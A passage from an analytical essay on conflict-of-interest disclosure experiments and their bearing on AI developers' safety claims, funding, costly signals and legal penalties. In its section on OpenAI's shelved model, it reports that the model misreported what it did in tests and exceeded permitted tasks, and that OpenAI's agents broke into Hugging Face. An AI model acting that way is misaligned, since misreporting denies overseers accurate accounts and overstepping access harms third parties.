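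A reader who knows the direction of a developer's bias may therefore correct its safety claim by the wrong amount, or not at all. In cheap-talk models, readers start with their own belief, such as that every level of safety is equally likely. A reader without a clear initial belief may start from the developer's claim instead.

### Advisers who can refuse the conflict

Advisers in the coin experiment could not turn down the payment scheme that created their conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) compared advisers who had to accept a conflict with advisers who could refuse it. Listeners saw nine dots from a grid of 900 and guessed how many of the 900 were filled in, earning $5 if they came within 10 of the right number. Advisers knew the exact number. Advisers who had a choice earned $10 if they accepted the conflict and the listener guessed at least 100 too high, or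 $5 if they refused it and the listener was accurate. Advisers who had no choice earned $5 for any guess that was too high, or $10 if it was at least 100 too high.

| Experiment | Disclosure | Advisers with a conflict | Advisers' average overstatement, in dots | Listeners within 10 dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No choice, 97 pairs | None | 100% | 29 | 27% |
| No choice, 97 pairs | Required | 100% | 92 | 13% |
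| Free to refuse, 101 pairs | None | 63% | 62 | 14% |
| Free to refuse, 101 pairs | Required | 33% | 8 | 35% |
| Free to refuse, 248 pairs | None | 39% | 57 | 30% |
| Free to refuse, 248 pairs | Required | 16% | 23 | 51% |
| Free to refuse, 248 pairs | Optional | 24% | 32 | 52% |

Disclosure made advice worse when advisers could not refuse the conflict of interest, as it had with the coins, but improved it when they could, because far fewer of them accepted the conflict. Money does not explain most of these refusals. In the experiment with 101 pairs, advisers who refused earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted, and about three-quarters of those who refused gave an ethical reason.

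Disclosure seems to have done little for listeners whose advisers accepted the conflict anyway. In the largest experiment, listeners who did not know about their adviser's conflict guessed 89 dots too high on average. When disclosure was compulsory, listeners who did know guessed 93 too high. The groups had only 29 and 14 listeners, but the comparison suggests that disclosure helped by changing advisers' choices rather than by helping listeners interpret the advice.

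Advisers who had chosen a conflict also did not exaggerate significantly more when they had to disclose it. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people find it harder to feel that disclosing a conflict entitles them to exaggerate when they chose the conflict themselves. Alternatively, disclosure may have changed which people accepted the conflict.

When disclosure was optional, all 65 advisers who refused the conflict of interest said so, and 11 of the 20 who accepted it also told their listeners. It is surprising that so many of the 20 disclosed, because in the theory of hidden bias a strongly biased expert would rather pass as a mildly biased one. Most of the 11 gave ethical reasons, such as the listener's right to know, and two thought listeners would infer the conflict from silence anyway. Listeners in the experiment learned when an adviser had declined to disclose, but outside the laboratory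 people may not notice that a disclosure is missing. Film studios, for example, earn more from a film they keep from critics before release than from one that critics have panned.

### Punishment, and an experiment with little effect

Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, studied disclosure when listeners could punish a biased adviser. Loewenstein and colleagues take the results as a sign that sanctions may make disclosure more effective. They also cite an experiment by Koch and Schmidt in which listeners seemed to learn how to react after many rounds of feedback. But Loewenstein and colleagues doubt that either remedy is practical where bias is hard to identify and people rarely learn whether the advice was right.

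AI safety claims are often vague, which makes them hard to prove false. California would have to prove a statement false before it could penalize a developer under SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk.

The extra exaggeration found with the coins does not appear in every experiment. In *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosure had little effect on how honest the advice was or how willing people were to follow it. The direction of the effect seems to depend on details of the setting, such as whether advisers can name any figure or only choose between two options.

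### Known and unknown bias

Chung and Harbaugh's *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* reports a more direct test of cheap-talk theory, with 80 students in four sessions. An expert knew which of two projects, A or B, was worth $10 to a client and which was worth nothing. The client could choose either project or an alternative worth a random amount up to $10. If the client took the alternative, the expert earned nothing. Otherwise, an unbiased expert earned $8 for either project, and a biased one earned $10 for A and $5 for B.

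The table shows behavior in the last five of ten rounds, after the students had had some practice.

| What clients knew about the expert | Recommended A when B was better | Recommended B when A was better | Clients who accepted a recommendation of A | Clients who accepted a recommendation of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| Biased towards A | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
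| Equally likely to be either | 56% if biased, 13% if unbiased | 19% if biased, 51% if unbiased | 52% | 72% |

When A was the better option, unbiased experts whom clients might suspect of favoring A still recommended B about half the time. They did this much less in the early rounds and seem to have learned that clients were readier to accept B. Theory predicts that honest experts under suspicion will slant their advice this way.

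By a rough calculation from these figures, disclosure made recommendations considerably more informative. Experts recommended the better project about 90% of the time when clients knew the expert was unbiased and 73% of the time when clients knew the expert was biased, for an average of 81%. When clients didn't know whether the expert was biased, the figure was about 65%. Theory suggests disclosure can have this effect when an expert may turn out to have no bias.

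The comparison probably overstates the gain somewhat. Every session ran the unknown-bias condition after the known-bias one, so experts may have lied more in the later condition partly because they had learned to. Chung and Harbaugh treat each session as a single observation because students in the same session influenced one another, which leaves only four observations.

Clients were too suspicious of experts with a known bias. Given how often those experts told the truth, clients would have done best to accept a recommendation of A about 68% of the time, but they did so only 45% of the time. When the bias was unknown, they were slightly too ready to accept B, perhaps because they didn't realize that unbiased experts had a reason to push it.

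Estimators in the coin experiment made the opposite mistake and discounted a known bias too little. This may be because they had to produce a number with the adviser's number in front of them, whereas clients could reject a recommendation and take an alternative whose value they knew. A regulator deciding whether to allow a launch is more like the client, and a member of the public trying to judge a model's risk is more like the estimator.

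### Trusting advice less and following it more

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that a disclosure can put pressure on the person who hears it. They ran six experiments with 1,170 people in all, half advisers and half choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice games, A or B, after meeting an adviser who recommended one. Game A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people preferred it in a trial without advisers. Most advisers could win a prize only if the chooser picked B, and most of these advisers recommended B.

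In the first experiment, 53% of choosers followed a recommendation of B when they didn't know about the adviser's conflict, and 81% did when the adviser had disclosed it in writing. Yet choosers who knew about the conflict agreed less that the adviser had put the choosers' interests first (2.86 compared with 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 5). They were also more likely to say that they wanted to help the adviser and that refusing would be uncomfortable.

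These choosers could see all the prizes and, on average, still rated game A as more attractive, so they were not being fooled. When an adviser says "I gain if you pick B," it can sound like a request. Sah and colleagues compare the choosers to people who give money to a beggar they would have crossed the street to avoid.

Higher stakes did not weaken the effect. With a top prize of $50, disclosure raised the share of choosers who followed the bad advice from 36% to 82%. Disclosure also raised the share, from 64% to 87%, in an experiment where advisers knew more than choosers about one of the prizes, as real experts usually do.

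The pressure to follow the advice fell when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict. In one experiment, 84% of choosers followed the bad advice if the adviser had told them about the conflict, compared with 52% if they had read about it in the researchers' instructions. In another, 92% followed it when advisers disclosed the conflict themselves, 72% when the researchers disclosed it with the adviser's knowledge, and 47% when the adviser didn't know that the chooser knew. Trust was about equally low in all three groups, so knowing about the conflict seems to reduce trust, while the social situation creates the pressure.

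Privacy also reduced the pressure to follow advisers who disclosed a conflict, but did not eliminate it. When choosers decided in front of such an adviser, 88% followed the bad advice, but only 50% stuck with it after the adviser had left and they could change their minds. Among those who decided in private from the start, 59% followed it, compared with 15% of those who decided in private without a disclosure.

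### The penalty for honest advisers

In most of these experiments, the adviser who disclosed a conflict also gave bad advice, so it was reasonable to trust that adviser less. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler ran six experiments with 1,766 people to test what happens when the advice is good. Most participants chose between two lotteries with the help of written advice.

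In the first experiment, an adviser recommended the better lottery to 374 people. Some also learned that the adviser would earn $10 if they took it, so the adviser's interest matched theirs. Disclosure raised the share who wanted a different adviser from 14% to 33%. That share also rose among people who had seen every prize and could check the recommendation themselves. In that group, disclosure raised the share who chose the worse lottery from 4% to 13%, apparently because some people rejected good advice from someone with a stake in it.

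The distrust carried over to a different task in an experiment with 164 students, who chose between a fixed sum and whatever share of $10 their adviser had decided to leave them. Those who had heard a disclosure preferred the adviser's split only when the fixed sum was $3.13 or less, compared with $3.69 for the others. Volunteering the information did not protect advisers. When the disclosure began "I would like you to know", the share who wanted a new adviser rose from 27% to 50%.

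Sah and Feiler argue that people treat a conflict of interest as a sign of bad character and overlook the possibility that an employer imposed it. That would explain why people penalize advisers who disclose a conflict even when the advice is good.

Disclosure can also show that an adviser has given up money. In an experiment with 541 people, some advisers recommended the better lottery even though they would have earned a bonus if the client took the worse one. Disclosing the bonus barely changed the share of clients who wanted to switch (20% compared with 19%). The penalty for having a conflict and the credit for resisting it seem to have canceled out. When advisers recommended the worse lottery, disclosure raised that share from 32% to 56%.

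Trust rose only when people also learned that the adviser had not chosen the conflict. In one experiment, 361 people received advice that went against the adviser's own interest. They rated the adviser's trustworthiness at 4.97 out of 7 without disclosure and 5.14 with it, which was not a significant difference. The rating rose to 5.47 when the researchers also explained that they had assigned the bonus and the adviser had no say in it.

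In another experiment, 212 people imagined that a doctor had advised against a CT scan for their daughter after a minor car accident. They trusted the doctor more if the doctor added that, as in most hospitals, each scan brought in a payment. No group heard about the payment without the mention of other hospitals, so the study does not show how much that mention contributed.

A developer that warns about its own model can expect the same kind of credit only from readers who think the warning hurts the developer.

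### Expert readers

Doctors and scientific reviewers resemble professional evaluators of safety claims more than students do. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American internists summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigor and stated funder, and 269 replied. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the stated funder was a drug company as when it was the National Institutes of Health.

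The doctors discounted rigorous industry-funded trials about as much as weak ones. If a funder's name is only a rough proxy for poor methods, someone who has read the methods should rely on it less. These doctors apparently treated industry funding as a general reason for doubt, which could leave patients worse off when the trial is sound.

*Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) describes an experiment by Silverman and colleagues in which doctors read summaries of research on a new drug. Disclosing the drug researchers' conflicts of interest had no significant effect on how likely the doctors were to prescribe it.

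John and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review*, tested 838 reviewers of 1,480 papers submitted to a medical journal. Reviewers who saw the authors' declarations gave an average rating of 2.74 out of 5, and those who did not gave 2.70, which is no meaningful difference. Reviewers had the whole paper and may have thought they could judge its quality directly. They may also have been so used to declarations that they barely noticed them.

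The kind of financial tie can affect how people respond to a disclosure. Robertson also describes an experiment in which Weinfurt and colleagues asked people whether they would join an imaginary medical trial. People were less willing to join when told that the researchers owned shares in a company with an interest in the results than when told that the company paid the researchers for each participant, or when told of no conflict. A funding disclosure that lists only the funders' names would omit the kind of tie.

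### When a second opinion is available

Robertson repeated the coin-jar task online with simulated advice, based on the average advice from the original experiment, and varied the conditions in which people received it. Disclosing a conflict helped people when unconflicted advice was also available. It could also help when the adviser knew only a little more than they did, but it tended to hurt when the adviser knew much more. Disclosure also usually hurt when conflicted advisers had given unbiased advice, because people moved away from good advice.

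People were poor judges of when they needed unconflicted advice, so Robertson doubts that they would pay for enough of it on their own. In a similar experiment, Loewenstein and colleagues found that people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, with or without disclosure, but gave it less weight when they could compare it with unconflicted advice. The comparison helped only if people saw both pieces of advice at the same time, they knew which adviser had the conflict, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased.

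Few readers of a developer's safety claim are in that position. The developer knows far more than they do, and outside assessments often appear after the claim or cover only part of it. Developers also choose how to summarize outside tests in their own announcements, as Anthropic did with the UK institute's test of Fable 5.

### From lone clients to regulators, investors and journalists

The most encouraging experimental results come from advisers who could refuse a conflict. Frontier developers cannot easily do so because they depend on large funders, but they have some choice over terms. A company that expected to publish its funders' conditions might refuse a payment that depended on launching by a certain date. Outside evaluators have more freedom to refuse conflicts, and METR already advertises that it takes no money from AI companies, much as the advisers who refused a conflict were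 eager to say so. The findings of Sah and Loewenstein therefore support funding disclosure more strongly for evaluators than for developers.

Moral licensing is harder to apply to AI developers. It depends on one person's guilt about misleading another, while a safety claim passes through researchers, executives, lawyers and publicists, who may never think about the funders' interests. Some of them might feel that a frank list of conflicts in a securities filing has warned everyone. But the list and the claim usually appear in different documents, for different readers, so the effect is probably weaker than it was when a bold note appeared directly under the advice.

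Strategic exaggeration does not depend on guilt, and companies may be better at it than students. How much they can exaggerate depends on the claim. A developer that reports results from a named test cannot raise its score without lying, but it can choose a test that makes its system look better or describe the results more favorably.

Most readers of safety claims should feel little of the social pressure that Sah and colleagues found, because they read in private, often learn about funders from the press, and owe the developer no favors. Officials who negotiate with a company face to face, and journalists who depend on it for interviews, are more like the participants who had to choose in front of their adviser. Officials could reduce the pressure by deciding after the meeting and learning about funders from a filing instead of from the company's representatives.

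The disclosure penalty may carry over more easily, because it requires only that a reader learn of a conflict and draw conclusions about the discloser's character. It would then be largest for the developer that discloses the most. Anthropic has disclosed far more about its funders than OpenAI, so a reader who knows only what each company has disclosed could wrongly conclude that Anthropic is more conflicted. Applying the same disclosure rules to all developers would reduce this problem.

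Developers could also reduce the penalty by explaining that the whole industry depends on such funders, as the doctor did with hospital payments. That would be a fair point about the developer's character, but a conflict can bias a claim just as much when everyone has it. A reader could therefore trust the developer more without having better grounds for believing its claims.

Regulators and professional investors have advantages the participants lacked, including time, specialist staff and experience with earlier claims. But the studies of doctors and reviewers give only limited reassurance that expertise leads to a precise correction, because these experts either discounted good and bad work alike or showed no measurable reaction.

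None of the experiments in the table below tested whether information about an AI company's funders helps people judge its safety claims. Such a test would need claims already known to be true or false, such as past statements that later evidence has confirmed or refuted. One group could read the claims with no funding information, a second with the funders' names, and a third with both the names and the terms of the funding. The researchers would then compare how well each group told true claims from false ones.

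| Study | Participants | What listeners learned | Effect on accuracy | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cain | 147 students | The adviser earned more for high estimates | Worse: advice rose from $20.16 to $24.16 and listeners' errors grew | Listeners discounted too little |
| Sah and Loewenstein, no choice | 97 pairs | The adviser earned more for high estimates | Worse: correct answers fell from 27% to 13% | Fell from 3.48 to 2.98 out of 5 |
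| Sah and Loewenstein, free to refuse | 101 and 248 pairs | Whether the adviser had accepted a conflict | Better: correct answers rose from 14% to 35% and from 30% to 51% | Higher when the adviser had refused |
| Church and Kuang | Laboratory participants | The adviser's conflict, with sanctions available | Sanctions may make disclosure work better | – |
| Ismayilov and Potters | Laboratory participants | The adviser's interests | Little effect | Little effect |
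| Chung and Harbaugh | 80 students | Whether the expert was biased | Better: correct recommendations rose from about 65% to 81% | Clients were too suspicious of a known bias |
| Sah and colleagues | 1,170 people in six experiments | The adviser gained from the worse choice | Worse choices: 53% rose to 81% in the first experiment | Fell from 3.35 to 2.86 out of 5 |
| Sah and Feiler, shared interest | 374 people | The adviser gained from the better choice | Slightly worse choices | Wish to switch rose from 14% to 33% |
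| Sah and Feiler, advice against interest | 541, 361 and 212 people | The adviser gave up a payment | Not the focus | Unchanged, or higher when the adviser had not chosen the conflict |
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 269 doctors | Who paid for a drug trial | Discounted strong and weak trials alike | Odds of being willing to prescribe about half as high for industry trials |
| Silverman and colleagues | Doctors | Authors' conflicts | – | No significant effect on prescribing |
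| John and colleagues | 838 peer reviewers | Authors' declarations | No meaningful change in ratings | No sign of a discount |

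## Safety commitments that cost the developer or its funders money

The experiments showed when people give an adviser credit for passing up money, but economists have a more exact account of when a sacrifice should persuade an observer. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence explained how employers could infer a worker's ability from education even if education didn't raise the worker's output. Suppose employers would pay an able worker 10 and a less able one nothing, but cannot tell them apart. The effort of each course is equivalent to losing 1 in pay for an able worker and 2 for a less able one. If employers pay 10 to anyone who completes six courses, an able worker gains 4 by studying, while a less able one would lose 2. If employers required only four courses, both kinds of worker would enroll, and if they required eleven, neither would.

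A safety commitment separates safe developers from unsafe ones only if it costs a safe developer less than being believed is worth and costs an unsafe developer more than that.

### A promise to pay damages

Suppose a developer can sign a binding promise to pay $500 million if its model causes a certain kind of harm. The chance of that harm is 1% if the model is safe and 10% if it is unsafe, so the promise costs a safe developer $5 million on average and an unsafe one $50 million. If a developer gains $10 million when outsiders think its model is safe rather than unsafe, signing would earn a safe developer a net $5 million on average and lose an unsafe one $40 million. Only safe developers would sign, so outsiders can infer from the signed promise that the model is safe.

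If the gain is $60 million, an unsafe developer would also profit from signing, as long as outsiders believed everyone who signed. But as more unsafe developers sign, outsiders trust the signature less, so signing is worth less. If half of all developers are unsafe, signing stops being profitable for the rest once a fifth of the unsafe ones have signed. The promise then still carries some information, but if the gain is above $100 million, it carries none.

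| Gain from being thought safe ($ million) | Safe developers | Unsafe developers | Chance that a developer who signs is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Don't sign | Don't sign | – |
| 10 | Sign | Don't sign | 100% |
| 60 | Sign | A fifth sign | 83% |
| 80 | Sign | Three-fifths sign | 63% |
| Above 100 | Sign | Sign | 50% |

Higher damages would make the promise convincing again. With these chances of harm, the damages have to be more than 10 times the gain to deter every unsafe developer, and less than 100 times for safe developers to accept them. For a gain of $60 million, the range is $600 million to $6 billion.

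Funding disclosure can help outsiders estimate what a developer gains from making a safety claim by showing how much capital and contracted spending depend on it. The same promise is more informative from a developer with plenty of cash than from one that must soon raise money to pay its cloud bills. Readers need to know the terms of the funding to tell the two apart.

The gain is smaller than the sums reported in a filing, because a developer gives up shares or takes on debt in return for capital, but it can still be very large. If a believable safety claim had raised Anthropic's share price by 1% at its November listing, the public sale would have brought in about $0.9 billion more. At the odds in the example, Anthropic would have had to risk more than $9 billion in damages for its promise to be fully convincing.

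A developer with only $100 million can't pay out $500 million, so promising to do so costs it at most $10 million on average, even if its model is unsafe. An insurer or a large funder could guarantee the rest. But if the guarantor can't tell safe models from unsafe ones and charges every developer the same fee, the promise costs them all the same and outsiders learn nothing from it. If the guarantor instead inspects each model and sets its fee accordingly, outsiders would learn more from the fee than from the developer's promise.

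### OpenAI's shelved model and paused training

A developer that withholds a model is admitting that the model isn't safe enough, so the sacrifice can't be a signal that the model is safe. The sacrifice may show how much the developer will give up for safety, which is evidence about the developer's bias.

Suppose a delay costs a developer $20 million in sales. A sincere developer values avoiding the harm the delay prevents at $30 million, and delays for that reason alone. An insincere one counts only the $5 million that the harm would cost it in lost customers and lawsuits. It will delay only if looking careful is worth more than $15 million to it, as it might be shortly before a share sale or a vote on regulation.

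On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Rai reported that the model did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do (*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

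OpenAI and its shareholders, including Microsoft, bore the cost. OpenAI could keep selling the older model, so it lost only the extra revenue that a more capable one would have earned. Outsiders can't estimate that loss well without the kind of accounts that listed companies must publish.

An insincere developer might well have made the same decision. Businesses don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI would probably have lost customers over these faults. The timing was also convenient. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) noted that the announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and a White House meeting with AI executives. Holding back a model that served its customers perfectly but endangered other people would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's sincerity.

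OpenAI's pauses in training may be better evidence, since customers don't see the risks of training. In August, the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Pausing was probably more expensive than continuing, but OpenAI paused after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. A company worried only about lawsuits would also have wanted to prevent a second break-in.

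OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, described this as a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported. Outsiders learn little from that description unless they can check it. A pause is expensive if OpenAI has to pay for computing power that it leaves idle, but it may cost much less if the company can switch the chips to paying customers who are waiting for capacity. The terms of its cloud contracts would show which is closer to the truth.

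OpenAI has also started publishing a measure of how well its models, from GPT-3.5 onward, predict text, to support its call for a common limit on development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. But the figures also show rapid progress, which could impress investors. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test because it is run on OpenAI's own code.

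### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

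The direct loss may be modest. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, little more than a day's revenue at the company's recent rate. The designation could cost much more by discouraging military contractors from using Claude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would share that cost because they resell Claude and do business with the military.

Anthropic could have had commercial reasons for its position. Many of its customers and employees probably approve of the restrictions, and the company may not have expected such a severe response. If it had cared only about money, though, it could have tried to settle once the response was clear. Any company would want to get rid of the designation, so the lawsuit itself is not a further sacrifice.

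The dispute is better evidence of how Anthropic responds to pressure than of how safe Claude is, because a developer with a dangerous model could object to autonomous weapons just as firmly. But if Anthropic refused a powerful customer at some cost to its largest funders, readers have reason to lower their estimate of those funders' influence, at least over which uses the company allows.

### The trust, the founders' share and the pledges

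Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven founders' holding company decides almost everything else through a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. Fortune reported in October 2026 that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote.

Of these arrangements, the trust is the biggest sacrifice for the founders and other shareholders, because it keeps them from choosing most of the directors. Investors might pay less for shares in a company they can't control, but they still bought $93.5 billion of them, so the company could bear any discount. An insincere founder would be reluctant to give up control of the board unless they expected the trustees to be compliant or knew the arrangement could change. The trust's power has no end date,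 but it can be amended.

The ban on direct shareholdings costs the trustees an opportunity to profit and removes one conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that they know enough about the models to challenge a safety claim.

The founders' controlling share is a weak signal of sincerity, because founders who care only about money or power also like to keep control. It does protect the company from shareholder pressure, which makes the founders' own motives more important. Their control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

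A founder who pledges to give away 80% of a stake would keep a fifth of any later rise in its value. The pledge reduces the personal reward for a misleading safety claim, but a fifth of a multibillion-dollar stake is still a lot of money, and the founder's chosen charities also gain from a high share price. An insincere founder could make the same pledge for publicity and delay the gifts. Completed gifts would be much more convincing, and a funding disclosure could report them.

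### Fines for false safety claims

Legal penalties can make false safety claims costly even when the developer gives up nothing in advance. A developer that lies risks a fine or a lawsuit, with little added expense for one that tells the truth. To deter lying, the penalty and the chance of getting caught must together be high enough to outweigh what the developer gains from the lie.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) both ban frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. They also ban large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their published safety frameworks. Both laws exempt statements from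 these bans if they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so an honest mistake in a risk grade should not lead to a fine.

Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The bans therefore would not usually cover a false claim that a chatbot gives sound medical advice. They apply to developers that exaggerate catastrophic risk as well as to those that understate it.

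| Law | Safety statements covered | Who can sue | What the developer could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and compliance with its framework | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
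| California's Unfair Competition Law | Misleading business statements on any subject | Attorney General, among others | $2,500 per violation, and profits from the misconduct |
| Federal law on share-sale filings | Statements in the filing that matter to investors | People who bought the shares | Buyers' losses, up to the offer price |

New York's RAISE Act sets maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, makes $1 million in sales in about eight minutes and $3 million in less than 24. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators originally set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million. Even $30 million equals about four hours of Anthropic's sales.

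The expected fine is smaller still, because the state won't catch every lie. If it proved one false statement in ten, a developer's first false statement would cost it $100,000 on average. A company of Anthropic's size would gain more than that from a lie that brought a launch forward by a day, even if only a thousandth of the day's revenue were extra profit.

The one-in-ten figure may be optimistic. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its Attorney General's suspicions. Unlike New York's law, though, SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report violations to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues.

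The bans might also discourage honest warnings. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on LessWrong, argued that companies may be safest not talking about catastrophic risk at all. The exception for good faith reduces this problem, and large developers still have to publish summaries of their risk assessments. But nothing obliges their executives to discuss catastrophic risk in interviews, and lawyers might well advise them not to.

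### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

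IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes claims under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. Four hundred violations would come to $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation, and a million violations would come to $2.5 billion.

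California also seeks any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. That remedy grows with the gain, so the legislature doesn't have to guess how much a future lie might be worth. It still wouldn't fully deter a developer that expected to get away with lying half the time, because the developer would keep half its gains on average. In Florida's complaint against OpenAI, the state's Attorney General seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable for harm to Floridians. An executive may fear a personal judgment more than a much larger one against the company.

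States that enforce safety commitments can also have a financial interest in the developers. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a state that depends on a few developers for tax revenue might hesitate to impose a penalty that would seriously harm them.

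### Liability to investors

Anthropic's listing exposed it to much larger penalties. Section 11 of the federal Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in a public offering recover losses caused by an untrue or misleading statement in the company's filing, if the statement mattered to investors. They don't have to prove that the company knew the statement was wrong. If such a statement caused Anthropic's shares to fall 10% below their offer price, buyers in the offering could together claim up to about $9 billion, more than 9,000 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

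The banks that managed the sale are also liable unless they can show they investigated the filing with reasonable care. Morgan Stanley, which leads a group of Anthropic's lenders, therefore had a reason to check the filing's safety statements. Its fees and loans alone would mostly have given it reasons to want the sale to succeed.

Section 11 covers only what is in the filing. It wouldn't cover the statement that Fable 5 was "safe for general use" unless the filing repeated it. It also compensates only investors, so a false reassurance about a danger to other people creates no liability if the share price never falls. Investors have at most three years from the offering to sue, and they may have no claim over a danger that takes longer to appear.

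Companies tend to fill their filings with warnings because investors sue over positive claims that turn out to be false. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weaker evidence of danger than the same warning at a product launch, where it might reduce sales.

Once a company is listed, investors can also sue over misleading statements elsewhere, such as in blog posts or interviews, but they generally have to show that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) describe such a case against Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*. In 2023, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, but Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Investors sued, and in March 2025 the court let key parts of the case proceed after comparing Cruise's public statements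 with the regulatory record.

The same court dismissed the complaint about Cruise's claim that its cars were "fully driverless", because investors would have understood this to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. It did not dismiss the complaint about "Level 4 autonomy", because an industry standard defines that term and the court could test the claim against the definition. Pao and colleagues, lawyers at Cooley, advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public because it is less likely to be held to such a definition.

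That is sensible legal advice, but it could make safety claims less informative. If a precise claim can lead to a lawsuit and a vague one can't, developers have a reason to be vague even when their results are good. State laws can counteract this by requiring precise reports. For example, when a developer's framework defines a risk tier, a court can test the claim that a model belongs in that tier.

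### Reputation and staff departures

Developers could argue that a damaged reputation would cost them far more than a fine. A 1% fall in the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $15 billion, and Amazon would lose about $1.6 billion of that on its Anthropic stock. Such losses could deter a developer and its funders from making a false claim, provided they expect the truth to come out while they still own their shares.

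Employees are among those most likely to know when a claim is false, and replacing senior researchers can easily cost more than $1 million. More than 1,000 AI workers signed a petition in July 2026 calling for a way to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To 'Pace' AI Development*. In September, the engineer Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and called for a pause. But ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that the companies used Coxon's post to highlight their safety efforts, so a resignation doesn't always hurt a developer's reputation.

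Coxon's complaint was also about the pace of the whole industry. A resignation over a particular false claim would be more informative, and probably more damaging to the developer. Employees who own shares have a financial reason to keep quiet about such a claim, at least until they can sell. If a funding disclosure stated how much stock employees hold and when they may sell it, readers could better judge how much reassurance to take from their silence.
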